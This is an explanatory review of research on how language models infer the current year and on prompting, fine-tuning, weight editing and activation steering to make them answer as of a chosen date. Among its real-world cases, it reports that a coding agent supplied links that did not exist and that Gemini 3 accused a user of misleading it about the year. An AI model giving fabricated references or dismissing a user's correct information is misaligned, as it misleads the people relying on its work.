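Results do not improve steadily with model size. Gemma 3 27B does worse than the 12B model on both measures, and in two of the small models the implied year follows the prompt more often than the stated year does, slightly in one and considerably in the other. But the largest Qwen model has the best result on both measures. Its implied year matched 187 targets, so the prompt must have moved it far from the model's training cutoff in many cases. The tests did not include the leading commercial models of 2026, and these figures are too irregular to predict how those models would do.

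The second method was the fine-tuning on shifted years, and the third was weight editing with two existing techniques. The team used ROME, which rewrites a single fact, to change the model's continuation of "The current year is". They used MEMIT, which makes many changes at once, to change which tense goes with which year. To keep the test fair, they trained the MEMIT edit on phrases such as "During {year} she" instead of "In {year} there". Neither the shifted fine-tuning nor the edits included a system prompt naming the target year. Each cell gives the stated year first and the implied year second.

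| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
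| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit moved the year it was aimed at and left the other at around 2020 to 2023. The edit for verb tense came within six years of every target, including 2223, which neither of the other methods could do. The paper doesn't report testing both edits together on one model, which seems the obvious next experiment since each works alone.

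Fine-tuning on shifted years made the implied year match the target exactly only for 2029. For 2029 and 2041, both the stated and the implied year came within a year of the target. But for all four past targets, the implied year was 2020, so fine-tuning probably didn't move it at all, even for 2017, where it came close to the target.

That forward success is weaker than it looks, because the implied year is only the first year in which the present and future become more likely than the past. A second score measured how well the model's choice of tense matched the target across every year from 1900 to 2250. For 2041, the fine-tuned model scored worse than it would have by treating past and non-past as equally likely in every year, while the weight edit scored close to perfect.

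These results are discouraging for someone who wants a model to answer as of 2005. The stated year is easy to set to 2005, but in this model only direct editing moved the implied year into the past, and it overshot to 1999.

### How much does verb tense matter?

A model whose implied year is 2022 may write about a 2024 election as a future event, even after the system prompt has given the right date. The study measures only the next word after a short fragment, so it doesn't measure how often such mistakes appear in full answers, or whether moving the implied year improves anything else, such as working out what "five years ago" means.

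In an appendix, van Adrichem and colleagues give direct evidence that a model's implied year is a poor predictor of which facts it will give. They asked OLMo 2 for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, including the Winter Olympics, the Nobel Peace Prize and the US president, wording each question three ways. For the Winter Olympics, PyeongChang would be a current answer from 2018 to 2021. The two base models, whose implied years are 2023 and 2024, gave an answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and made one up for the other 15%. After fine-tuning, the models refused to answer 54% of the prompts.

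A model can use the right tense for 2022 and still name an earlier president, so the year implied by its tense is a poor guide to whether its facts fit a target date.

The implied year also seems to depend on the prompt giving the year as a number. Another test replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. The past tense remained the most probable for all 29 events, including those after the cutoff. This may be partly because people mostly write "During the..." about things that have already happened. But people often name an event without its year in ordinary writing, and the verb test doesn't cover those cases.

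Describing the verb result as "the model thinks it is 2023" is misleading, because simple counts of the training text give nearly the same year and the internal signal responds to a number in a sum. The test shows a strong language habit that indicates roughly when the training text ends. This habit is useful for dating a model whose developer gives no cutoff, but much less useful for predicting what the model will tell a user.

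### Chatbots that disputed the date

Mistakes about the present year have caused trouble in real products. The best-known case involves the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it insisted that it was 2024 and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model as saying it had "a massive case of temporal shock".

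The model started from 2024 because that was the latest year in its training data. Why it rejected the correction is less clear, since the Stanford results show that a prompt can often change the stated year. One difference is that Karpathy gave the date as a user in conversation, while the researchers put it in the system prompt. Models may be less likely to accept a claim from a user, but nobody has tested this explanation on Gemini 3.

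Earlier and later reports describe the same kind of mistake. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a developer reported finding a note in the model's April 2025 reasoning that dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and probably came from a faulty system clock. When asked about this, the model's reply contained an apology, followed by the claim that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

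A mistake about the year can also affect a model's work. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Google's coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references for some of the site's claims, but supplied links that did not exist. It explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. A model's account of its own error isn't strong evidence of the cause, but the same user got real, current links from the ordinary Gemini website. Individual reports like these don't show how often such mistakes happen.

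### How developers supply the date

Developers now deal with the problem mainly by telling the model the date. Google's developer guide, *Prompt design strategies*, recommends a clause for Gemini 3 Flash that tells the model to follow the date it has been given when it writes search queries, ending with "Remember it is 2026 this year." This matters because a model that can search the web may still put the wrong year in its query and get old results. The guide also recommends a line giving the model its knowledge cutoff, January 2025.

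OpenAI gives the opposite advice in its guide to GPT-5.5, which tells developers to leave out the current date because the model already has it. In the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, some developers object to OpenAI adding a date to prompts sent through its API and would prefer to control this themselves. Because the date changes every day, a test repeated the next day no longer has exactly the same input.

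Anthropic has told its models the date since at least 2024, and its instructions distinguish that date from the end of the model's knowledge. A July 2024 prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) gives the current date and says that the model's knowledge ends in August 2023. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would when talking to someone from the current date.

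The wording has changed little since. In the prompt dated 9 November 2026, on Anthropic's Indonesian-language page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the informed person is from May 2026. The newer prompt adds that if a user asks who holds an office, the model should give the latest name it knows, mention that this may be out of date, and recommend a web search. This is sensible advice, but it works only if the model produces the latest name, and an instruction about dates can't guarantee that when older names are more common in the training text.

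These instructions also don't cover every user. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published prompts are for the company's own apps, specifically some chats with web search turned off, and that updates to them don't apply to its API. A developer building a separate product on the same model therefore has to check whether the model receives the date, and add it if not.

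## Can an existing model be changed so that it answers from a chosen year?

Prompting a model, fine-tuning it or changing its activations can each bring its answers closer to a chosen year, but only partly. Llama 2's best score on 2022 answers is about half its score when an answer from any year counts as correct. Much of the evidence concerns Llama 2, which is now three years old, and the tests on newer models have used fairly small open ones.

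### Prompting and fine-tuning towards 2022

Zhao and colleagues tried three methods on their TAQA questions.

Time-aware prompting adds the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" after the question and puts five sample questions before it, each with its correct answer for 2022. One sample question is about the current drivers of the Mercedes Formula One team, and its answer is Lewis Hamilton and George Russell. The researchers chose the samples by repeatedly drawing five from the 200 most popular training questions and keeping the set that worked best on a separate group of questions.

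Target-year fine-tuning trains a model to answer from a chosen year without a date in the prompt. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 questions paired with their answers for that year. To choose the questions, they sampled ten answers to each candidate question from the original model and kept the questions on which it came closest to the right answer. They did this because training a model on facts it hasn't learned can encourage it to make things up.

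Adaptive fine-tuning allows for gaps in the model's knowledge. If the model never learned who held a post in 2022, the best it can do is name the holder from 2021. For each training question, the method starts at 2022 and works backwards, drawing ten answers from the model for each year, until one matches that year's correct answer with an F1 score above 0.7. It then trains the model to state that year before answering.

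These are the scores for the largest Llama 2, out of 100.

| Llama 2 70B | 2021 answers | 2022 answers | Any year's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted to 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompted to 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The paper's headline figure is a 62% improvement on 2022 answers, from 17.2 for the unaligned model to 27.9 after fine-tuning. The prompt alone raises the score to 27.4, a 59% improvement, so people who can only prompt a model still get nearly all of the benefit for that year. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model added half a point for 2022 but did more for 2021, where the fine-tuned model scored 29.2 against 25.9 for the prompt. Fine-tuning also spares users from adding a date and five samples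 to every question.

The table also shows that these methods move a model towards a particular year. Targeting 2021 or 2022 raised the score for that year much more than the score for the other. A general improvement at answering questions would have raised both scores about equally.

Most of the prompt's effect seems to come from the samples. Stating the year alongside samples whose answers never change gave 24.4 on 2022 answers, while using the dated samples without the year gave 27.6. Dated answers such as Hamilton and Russell apparently indicate 2022 at least as well as stating the year does, although the comparison favours the dated samples because the researchers had selected the best set.

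Adaptive fine-tuning had the highest any-year score, so the model gave fewer answers that had never been right. But it did slightly worse than the other methods on 2022 answers, even on the more lenient decayed score (40.0, against 40.7 for ordinary fine-tuning). The researchers graded only the answer and didn't check the year the model gave with it, which there is reason to doubt. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* reports that eight models' scores on up-to-date questions drawn from Wikipedia fell by an average of 21.7% when the date had to be right as well as the answer.

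### Did the model learn a year or just the answers?

Fine-tuning can raise a test score without changing which year a model favours. For example, it might have taught Llama 2 some of the test answers. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues never used questions from the same Wikipedia page for both training and testing. If the model had still learned useful facts in training, its accuracy should have improved most on the test questions most similar to the training questions, but it didn't.

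The model might also have learned only to reply in the short form that scores well on the test. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned it on TAQA questions with answers from randomly chosen years. This version's answers did not move towards the present, and neither did those of the version trained on Natural Questions. The random-year control is more convincing because it differs from the real method only in the dates of the answers.

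The paper's evidence that fine-tuning draws out old knowledge rather than adding new knowledge is weaker. The unaligned 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 on 2022 answers. Training it on 5,000 questions picked at random raised the score to 19.5, and training it on questions it could already half answer raised it to 20.5. Random questions therefore produced most of the gain, although the paper treats the result as confirmation. The larger improvement on popular subjects than on obscure ones is better evidence, because a model has probably learned more about popular subjects and so has more to draw out.

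The effect doesn't require a large model. The smallest Llama 2 model's score rose from 10.4 to 17.6, a relative gain of 69%, larger than the main gain reported for the largest model.

### Earlier target years

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest model to 2010, 2015, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Fine-tuning to 2010 gave 2.8 times the unaligned model's score on 2010 answers, probably in part because the unaligned model did poorly on that year. Fine-tuning worked best for 2019, and it worked better for 2010 and 2015 than for 2022 and 2023. As expected, 2023 was hard because it is after the model's training cutoff.

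Fine-tuning to 2015 gave the highest any-year score. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that answers from 2015 contradict the model's existing knowledge least, so training on them does the least damage.

These results show that the model more often names the right person for 2010, but not that it keeps later events out of a longer answer. The later facts are presumably still in its weights. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) points out that unlearning, the usual technique for removing knowledge, aims to erase it permanently, whereas reasoning from a past date requires a model to set knowledge aside temporarily. The model's verb tenses also may not shift along with its facts. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on shifted years, the year implied by its verb tenses mostly stayed the same.

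In *Ticktack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried further training over much longer spans of history. They name years by the sexagenary cycle, a traditional Chinese calendar that repeats every 60 years, so 1965 and 2025 have the same name. Little text exists about any one ancient year, and grouping years this way spreads the training text more evenly. Wherever a year appears in the text, the method adds a code for its place in the cycle and a value that distinguishes it from other years with the same name.

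The team compared this with ordinary further training. On a standard set of questions about recent facts, the F1 score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B rose from 6.7 to 27.2 with ordinary training and to 27.4 with the new calendar. On the team's own questions, which go back to 75,000 BCE, its accuracy rose from 73.7% to 78.1% with ordinary training and to 82.8% with the calendar. For this model, the calendar had a clear advantage over ordinary training only on the questions covering long periods. The method also needs a year in the text, so it helps a model use a date it is given but doesn't set a default year.

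### Arithmetic on a model's weights

Fine-tuning needs suitable training data and a separate run for every target year. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, found a partial shortcut, which they call time vectors. They fine-tune a model on text from one period t and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

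Here θ_pre stands for the original weights, θ_t for the fine-tuned weights, and τ_t for the time vector. Adding τ_t back to the original weights simply restores the fine-tuned model. The useful step is to mix the vectors for two years, j and k, to get a model for a year between them:

θ_new = θ_pre + α·τ_j + (1 − α)·τ_k, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.50 originally, 0.58 after fine-tuning on news from 2012 and 0.54 after fine-tuning on news from 2016. For this weight, the two vectors are 0.08 and 0.04. Because 2013 is closer to 2012 than to 2016, α, the share given to the 2012 vector, might be 0.75, which gives 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.57. An equal mix, for 2014, gives 0.56. The same calculation applies to every weight and requires no text from 2013 or 2014.

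The researchers tested this on T5, an older family of Google models, with three tasks, which were predicting news text, summarising news articles, and assigning politicians' tweets to a party. They had separate data for each year from 2012 to 2016 for the news tasks and from 2015 to 2020 for the tweets. The table gives the largest model's results, averaged over the years between the first and the last. Lower perplexity is better. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

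| Model | News text (perplexity) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | Party of tweets (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 69.7 |
| Equal mix of the two | 13.77 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
| Best mix for each year | 13.75 | 40.1 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the year itself | 13.65 | 42.4 | 83.4 |

On party identification, the equal mix closes 58% of the gap between the better of the two outer-year models and the model fine-tuned on the target year. It closes 37% of the gap for news text and only 8% for summaries. The gap for news text was already small, since even fine-tuning on the right year lowers perplexity by little more than 1%.

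Years that are close in time have more similar vectors, and the less similar two years' vectors are, the worse one year's model tends to do on the other year's text. Months also show a faint seasonal pattern, so a model fine-tuned on news from one January does slightly better than expected on news from other Januaries.

Nylund and colleagues also tried to adapt models to later years without labelled data from those years. For example, a developer might have tweets with party labels from 2015 but only unlabelled tweets from 2020. The method takes the 2015 classifier's vector, adds the vector for general 2020 tweets and subtracts the vector for general 2015 tweets, scaling each by its own multiplier. This often improved results on later years, especially distant ones, though the smallest model gained nothing on the party task. The reported gains are probably too high, because the researchers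 tried hundreds of combinations of multipliers and reported the best. Enlarging the 2015 vector alone, with no information about 2020, also improved results in many cases, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to the change of date.

Averaging the vectors for all years failed to produce one model that suits every year. With the smallest T5, the averaged model had a perplexity of 34.7 on news text, slightly worse than the best single-year model, while a model trained on all the years together reached 29.2. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024) covers a different setting, in which a developer merges new specialist models as they arrive to accumulate abilities rather than to match a year.

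Time vectors help a model fit the language of a period. Nylund and colleagues did not test their models on questions like those in TAQA, so it is unclear whether mixing the vectors for 2012 and 2016 would make a model name the right office-holders for 2014.

### Adding a year to the activations

A model can also be steered, which means altering its activations while it reads a prompt and leaving its weights unchanged. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) steered Llama 2 and compared steering with their own versions of Zhao and colleagues' methods.

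To steer towards 2022, they run the text "2022" through the model and save the activations at a given layer. They do the same with the word "recent". When the model later reads an undated question, they add a multiple of the saved activations at the start of the question:

new activation = original activation + 2 × activation("2022") − 1 × activation("recent")

The subtraction is meant to weaken the model's default for what counts as recent. Doing this in every layer from the 4th to the 20th worked best for the largest model.

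The table below shows the two teams' results for the largest model on 2022 answers. The second row leaves out Zhao and colleagues' dated samples so that the prompts are comparable.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Govindan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undated question | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Year stated in the prompt | 24.4 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 17.7 |
| Steering to 2022 | not tested | 19.1 |

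The retest also found that both the prompt and fine-tuning helped, but the gains were much smaller. Fine-tuning improved the score by 36%, compared with 62% in the original. One reason is that Govindan and colleagues lacked the hardware to retrain all of the largest model, so they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. That can't fully explain the gap, because they did retrain all of the 13-billion-parameter model, and it scored 13.7, while Zhao and colleagues' version scored 20.5. The retest's models scored lower even before alignment, so the two teams' test procedures must have differed.

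Steering beat the prompt at all three model sizes, and beat fine-tuning on the largest and smallest models. Its lead over fine-tuning on the largest model may only reflect the weakness of LoRA, as Govindan and colleagues suspect. They also used 1,000 questions from the test set to search for the best steering layers and wordings, an advantage the prompt didn't have.

The same paper suggests that some of the benefit of fine-tuning on this kind of test may come from making the model guess more often rather than from giving it a better sense of the date. On those 1,000 questions, the unaligned 13-billion-parameter model answered "I don't know" 110 times, the steered version 94 times, and the fine-tuned version three times.

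All the methods worked far better on familiar facts. The team asked the models who led the government in each of about 175 countries. For 2010, the largest Llama 2 scored 20.0 when the question had no date and 55.6 when it named the year, and the best form of steering reached 63.4. TAQA's questions are often about obscure competitions and awards, so models score low on it partly because they lack knowledge that no form of alignment can supply.

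Preparing the activations to steer a model towards a new year takes about 0.05 seconds, compared with 30 minutes of fine-tuning for the largest model, so a user could switch between years at will. Steering worked only in roughly the first third of the model's layers. With steering in a later layer, the answers went back to the year the model had favoured before.

### Attention heads that respond to dates

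In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that use a date in the prompt. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another, and the smallest Llama 2 has 1,024 of them.

They began with prompts that named a year, such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was". For each connection e in the model, they estimated how much the correct answer depended on it:

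S(e, T) = log p(answer | prompt with year T) − log p(answer | the same prompt, with e switched off)

Keeping only the connections with high values gives a map of what the model uses for that fact. The team drew such maps for sports teams, presidents, company leaders and defence spending in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for facts that don't change, such as the properties of shapes. Two attention heads, which the team calls temporal heads, appeared in nearly all the maps for dated facts and in none of the others.

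They then switched these heads off. The figures below are the average probability, in per cent, of the right answer for dated and unchanging facts, and the F1 score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz.

| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
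| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Removing the temporal heads hurt performance on dated facts and hardly changed the rest. But Llama 2 kept 86% of its original probability on dated facts without its two, so most of its ability to use a date must come from other parts of the model. Several "backup" heads, which appear in some of the maps, may account for part of it.

The heads also appeared, though more weakly, when the prompt described the year in words, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", instead of giving the number 2004. They did not appear for Roman numerals or the number of sides of a triangle.

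Park and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by copying a head's output from prompts that the model got right, multiplying it by 1, 3 or 6, and adding it at the date in a prompt that the model got wrong. In one case this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president from 2008 to 2012. When they tried every head in turn, one of the two temporal heads succeeded most often. They present this as a demonstration on selected errors. It corrects how the model handles a year already in the prompt, but does not show that the heads could set a date for questions without one.

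### Weaker results in newer models

In 2026, Govindan and colleagues studied the subject with three newer small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. They built a new set of about 26,000 questions with answers from 2010 to 2025. When they applied Park and colleagues' method to Gemma 2, it again found heads that respond to dates, in the early layers.

The researchers focused mainly on the feed-forward layers, which lie between the layers of attention heads and store much of a model's factual knowledge. They used transcoders, which approximate one of these layers while breaking its output into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to any year that starts with 20, and others to one particular year. Others respond to the content of a period, including one for language about the coronavirus pandemic. These features become active for people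 and events from certain years even when the prompt contains no number, which fits the earlier finding that dated sample answers work as well as a stated year.

Switching off 31 of the general year features in Gemma 2 lowered its F1 score on questions that named 2020 from 91 to 38. Switching off 31 features chosen at random lowered it only to 74. The model scored 51 when the question had no year, so without the year features it often gave a wrong answer that differed from its usual undated one.

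Turning features up was much less effective. The team amplified about 40 features for each year by a factor of five, then asked questions without a date.

| Target year | Undated question | Steered | Year named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 35.1 |
| 2021 | 8.5 | 15.7 | 37.0 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 41.6 |
| 2023 | 4.6 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 14.8 |

Steering improved the score for every year, but naming the year always did better, the opposite of the result for Llama 2. The team suspects that the method was too crude, since it amplified the year at almost every token and left words such as "current" in the question, which could pull the model back towards its usual year. The difference could also arise because the model is far smaller than the largest Llama 2, or because the method amplified selected features instead of adding all the activations for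 "2022". Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Until someone does, putting the year in the question is the better way to get a newer model to answer as of 2022.

### Steering towards a historical era

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steer models across centuries. They divide English and Chinese into Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern periods. Old English covers 450 to 1150, and Early Modern English covers 1500 to 1700. They use four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families.

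To find the direction for an era, they instruct a model to write as someone living then, and give it 15 tasks, such as describing a spring morning or explaining how to treat a fever. They average the activations and subtract the average for the same tasks in a modern voice. In some versions they also mix in activations from real historical texts, or fit a smooth curve through the eras so that they can aim for a point between two of them. While the model writes, they change each activation h at the chosen layer to

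h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the direction for the era, ‖h‖ is the size of the activation, and λ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The change is therefore always 5% to 15% as large as the activation itself.

The steered models became better at predicting text from the matching era. On Old English texts held back for testing, steering towards Old English gave much lower perplexity than steering towards later periods.

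To test knowledge, the team asked questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and measured what share of the people and things in the answers came from after the target era. With the best version of the method for each model, the share was 19% for Llama 3.1, 26% for Gemma 2 and the base Qwen2.5, and 30% for the Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions. These shares are high, given that the target eras span centuries and end in 1700 for English. Results also varied greatly between answers. In these tests, the paper compares several ways of calculating the direction, but not with simply giving the model the instruction from which the direction came.

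It is also doubtful that the direction represents time separately from language. When An and colleagues added the Old English direction while a model read a request in modern Chinese, the model replied in Old English. They see this as evidence that the two languages share a representation of history. A simpler explanation is that the direction strongly pushes the model towards writing Old English. Their attempt to remove style from the direction supports this explanation for the oldest period, where more modern knowledge returned. For the two later periods, removing style did little harm and sometimes helped.

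In one of their examples, the basic Qwen2.5 was asked how one should live a good life. Without steering, it replied in Chinese that everyone has their own experiences and values. Steered towards Old Chinese, it named filial piety and reverence as the two most important things and quoted the *Book of Rites*. With the Early Modern English direction, it recommended knowing oneself and seeking virtue. The moral content clearly changed along with the style, but these are selected examples, and the team did not measure how often this happens or whether the answers match what people of the time believed. One of the 15 tasks used to calculate the direction also asks for the qualities of a virtuous person, so some of this content may have come from the model's imitation of the period.

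The other experiments tested short factual answers, text prediction, summaries or tweet classification. None of them measured whether a model set to 2010 would also express the attitudes of 2010.

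## Can a prompt make a model ignore what came after a date?

A prompt can usually stop a model from answering a direct question with information from after a date, but it is much less successful at keeping later knowledge from affecting the answer in other ways. The usual method is a prompted cutoff, which instructs the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date.

Ignoring what came after a date is more demanding than choosing the stored answer that was right in a given year, because later facts must not affect any answer. Later facts are also hard to isolate. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that the events after a date determine both the outcome of a forecasting question and much of the text written afterwards. Suppose the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. Even if a model has never read a report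 of the outcome, articles from 2024 about factory closures or interest rates contain clues about what happened.

People who test forecasting ability need prompted cutoffs most. Waiting for the outcome of a forecast can take years, so many testers run a backtest, which asks the model about past events as of a date before they happened. A high score means little if the model's training data included the outcomes. Researchers who want to simulate past opinion have a similar problem. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, give the example of asking how "New Woman" novels changed early twentieth-century attitudes to marriage. The experiment would fail if the model's answers reflected a later century's views of marriage.

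### Three tests of a prompted cutoff

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests two prompts on three sets of questions. The first tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of the year before the cutoff year. The model must assume that it never learned anything later, even if something seems obvious, and reply with only the answer. The second prompt allows silent step-by-step thinking but forbids any reasoning about later events.

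- The factual set has 675 yes-or-no questions whose answers changed at some point since 1960. One asks whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. With a cutoff year of 2021, the right answer is no.
- The semantic set has 303 words and phrases that are new or have gained a new meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, a model should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.
- The counterfactual set has 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question leaves out. With a cutoff of 2018, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because only the pandemic moved them to 2021.

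For the factual and counterfactual sets, the prompt succeeded if the model changed the answer it gave without a cutoff. For the semantic set, the team used a program that turns each definition into a list of numbers, so that the cosine between two lists measures how similar the definitions are. For a model's definition d, they calculated

share(d) = cos(d, old meaning) / [cos(d, old meaning) + cos(d, new meaning)]

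and counted a success if this share was higher with the prompt than without it.

Averaged over both prompts and three models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o), the success rate was 82.5% on the factual set, 70.0% on the semantic set and 19.2% on the counterfactual set. The semantic result is weaker than it looks, because any movement towards the old meaning counts as a success, so a prompt that reworded definitions at random should pass about half the time.

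The team also tested two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These are the success rates with the first prompt.

| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

### Why indirect knowledge gets through

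In the Bitcoin question, the model has to withhold the answer itself, so it can follow the prompt by picking the other option. The Olympics question is harder because it doesn't mention the pandemic. The model has to identify "2021" as the result of something that happened after 2018, discard it, and infer what people in 2018 expected. A model that answers immediately skips these steps and gives the year it associates most strongly with the Tokyo Olympics. The reasoning models' much higher scores on the counterfactual set fit this explanation.

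Gao and colleagues suggest two further causes, neither of which they tested. Some training text has no date attached, and the examples used in post-training may not include instructions like these.

Some of the failures may also come from flawed questions. In one item, a model answering as of 2021 has to predict how Nvidia's shares will perform in 2023. The answer marked correct is "gradual growth", although a forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have said something else. Another item, with a cutoff at the end of 2004, is about when YouTube launched its Partner Program. The correct option is "Never launched", but nobody could have understood the question then because YouTube didn't exist.

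### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added short steps to the first of these prompts. In Self-Recall, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff and then answers. In Question-Recall, it first writes one sentence about relevant events and their years, or says that nothing relevant had happened by the cutoff. They also combined the two and compared them with the common instruction to think step by step.

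They used the same three question sets but kept only the factual and counterfactual questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. They also scored the counterfactual set more strictly, requiring a model to choose the answer that was right under the cutoff rather than just change its answer. These are the strict scores.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
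| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With step-by-step thinking | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The combination helped every model on these questions but still failed on 30% to 41% of them. On the factual set, it raised Llama's success rate from 68.1% to 80.3% and GPT-4o's from 64.7% to 74.3%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell slightly. The semantic scores rose by less than five points.

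Step-by-step thinking halved GPT-4o's score, which seems to conflict with the success of the reasoning models. This may be because thinking step by step can bring up facts that the model is supposed to ignore. In one sample output, about the YouTube Partner Program, the model wrote that it would rely on "pre-2005 knowledge" and, in the same sentence, that the program began around 2007. Reasoning models may be better at checking such facts against the cutoff, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, lost almost nothing.

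The two studies also got different results for the original prompt. On the more lenient measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of counterfactual questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second. The second study left out some questions and offered four possible answers, while the first describes two, but neither difference obviously explains a fourfold gap. The gap is larger than any improvement from the recall prompts, so the 19.2% figure is a poor guide to how often a prompted cutoff will fail elsewhere.

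Asai and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether the distance between event and cutoff matters. It covers 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth, and includes only events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. Each question asks whether an event of that name has ever occurred, with cutoffs from the year of the event back to nine years before it. With the plain instruction, the model succeeded 67.3% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. With the combined recall prompt, it averaged 89.5%, and its success rate varied little with distance.

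However, the right answer is "No" at all ten cutoffs. A prompt that made the model say "No" more often would score just as well, and a model that always said "No" would score 100%. The test would be more convincing if it also included cutoffs after each event, when the right answer is "Yes".

A model can also answer correctly while plainly violating the cutoff. In its step-by-step reasoning about the Bitcoin question, one model wrote that El Salvador's assembly had passed the law on 9 June 2021. It then wrote that its knowledge ended in 2020 and answered "No", which counts as a success. With Self-Recall, a model stated that its knowledge ended before 2003, then gave the modern definition of "flash mob". The researchers acknowledge that their method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

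### When the later facts go unmentioned

A model may avoid mentioning later facts and still use them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. 201 of the questions were settled before all nine tested models' training cutoffs, and 276 were settled after all of them. The researchers asked each model to give a probability p for each event using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

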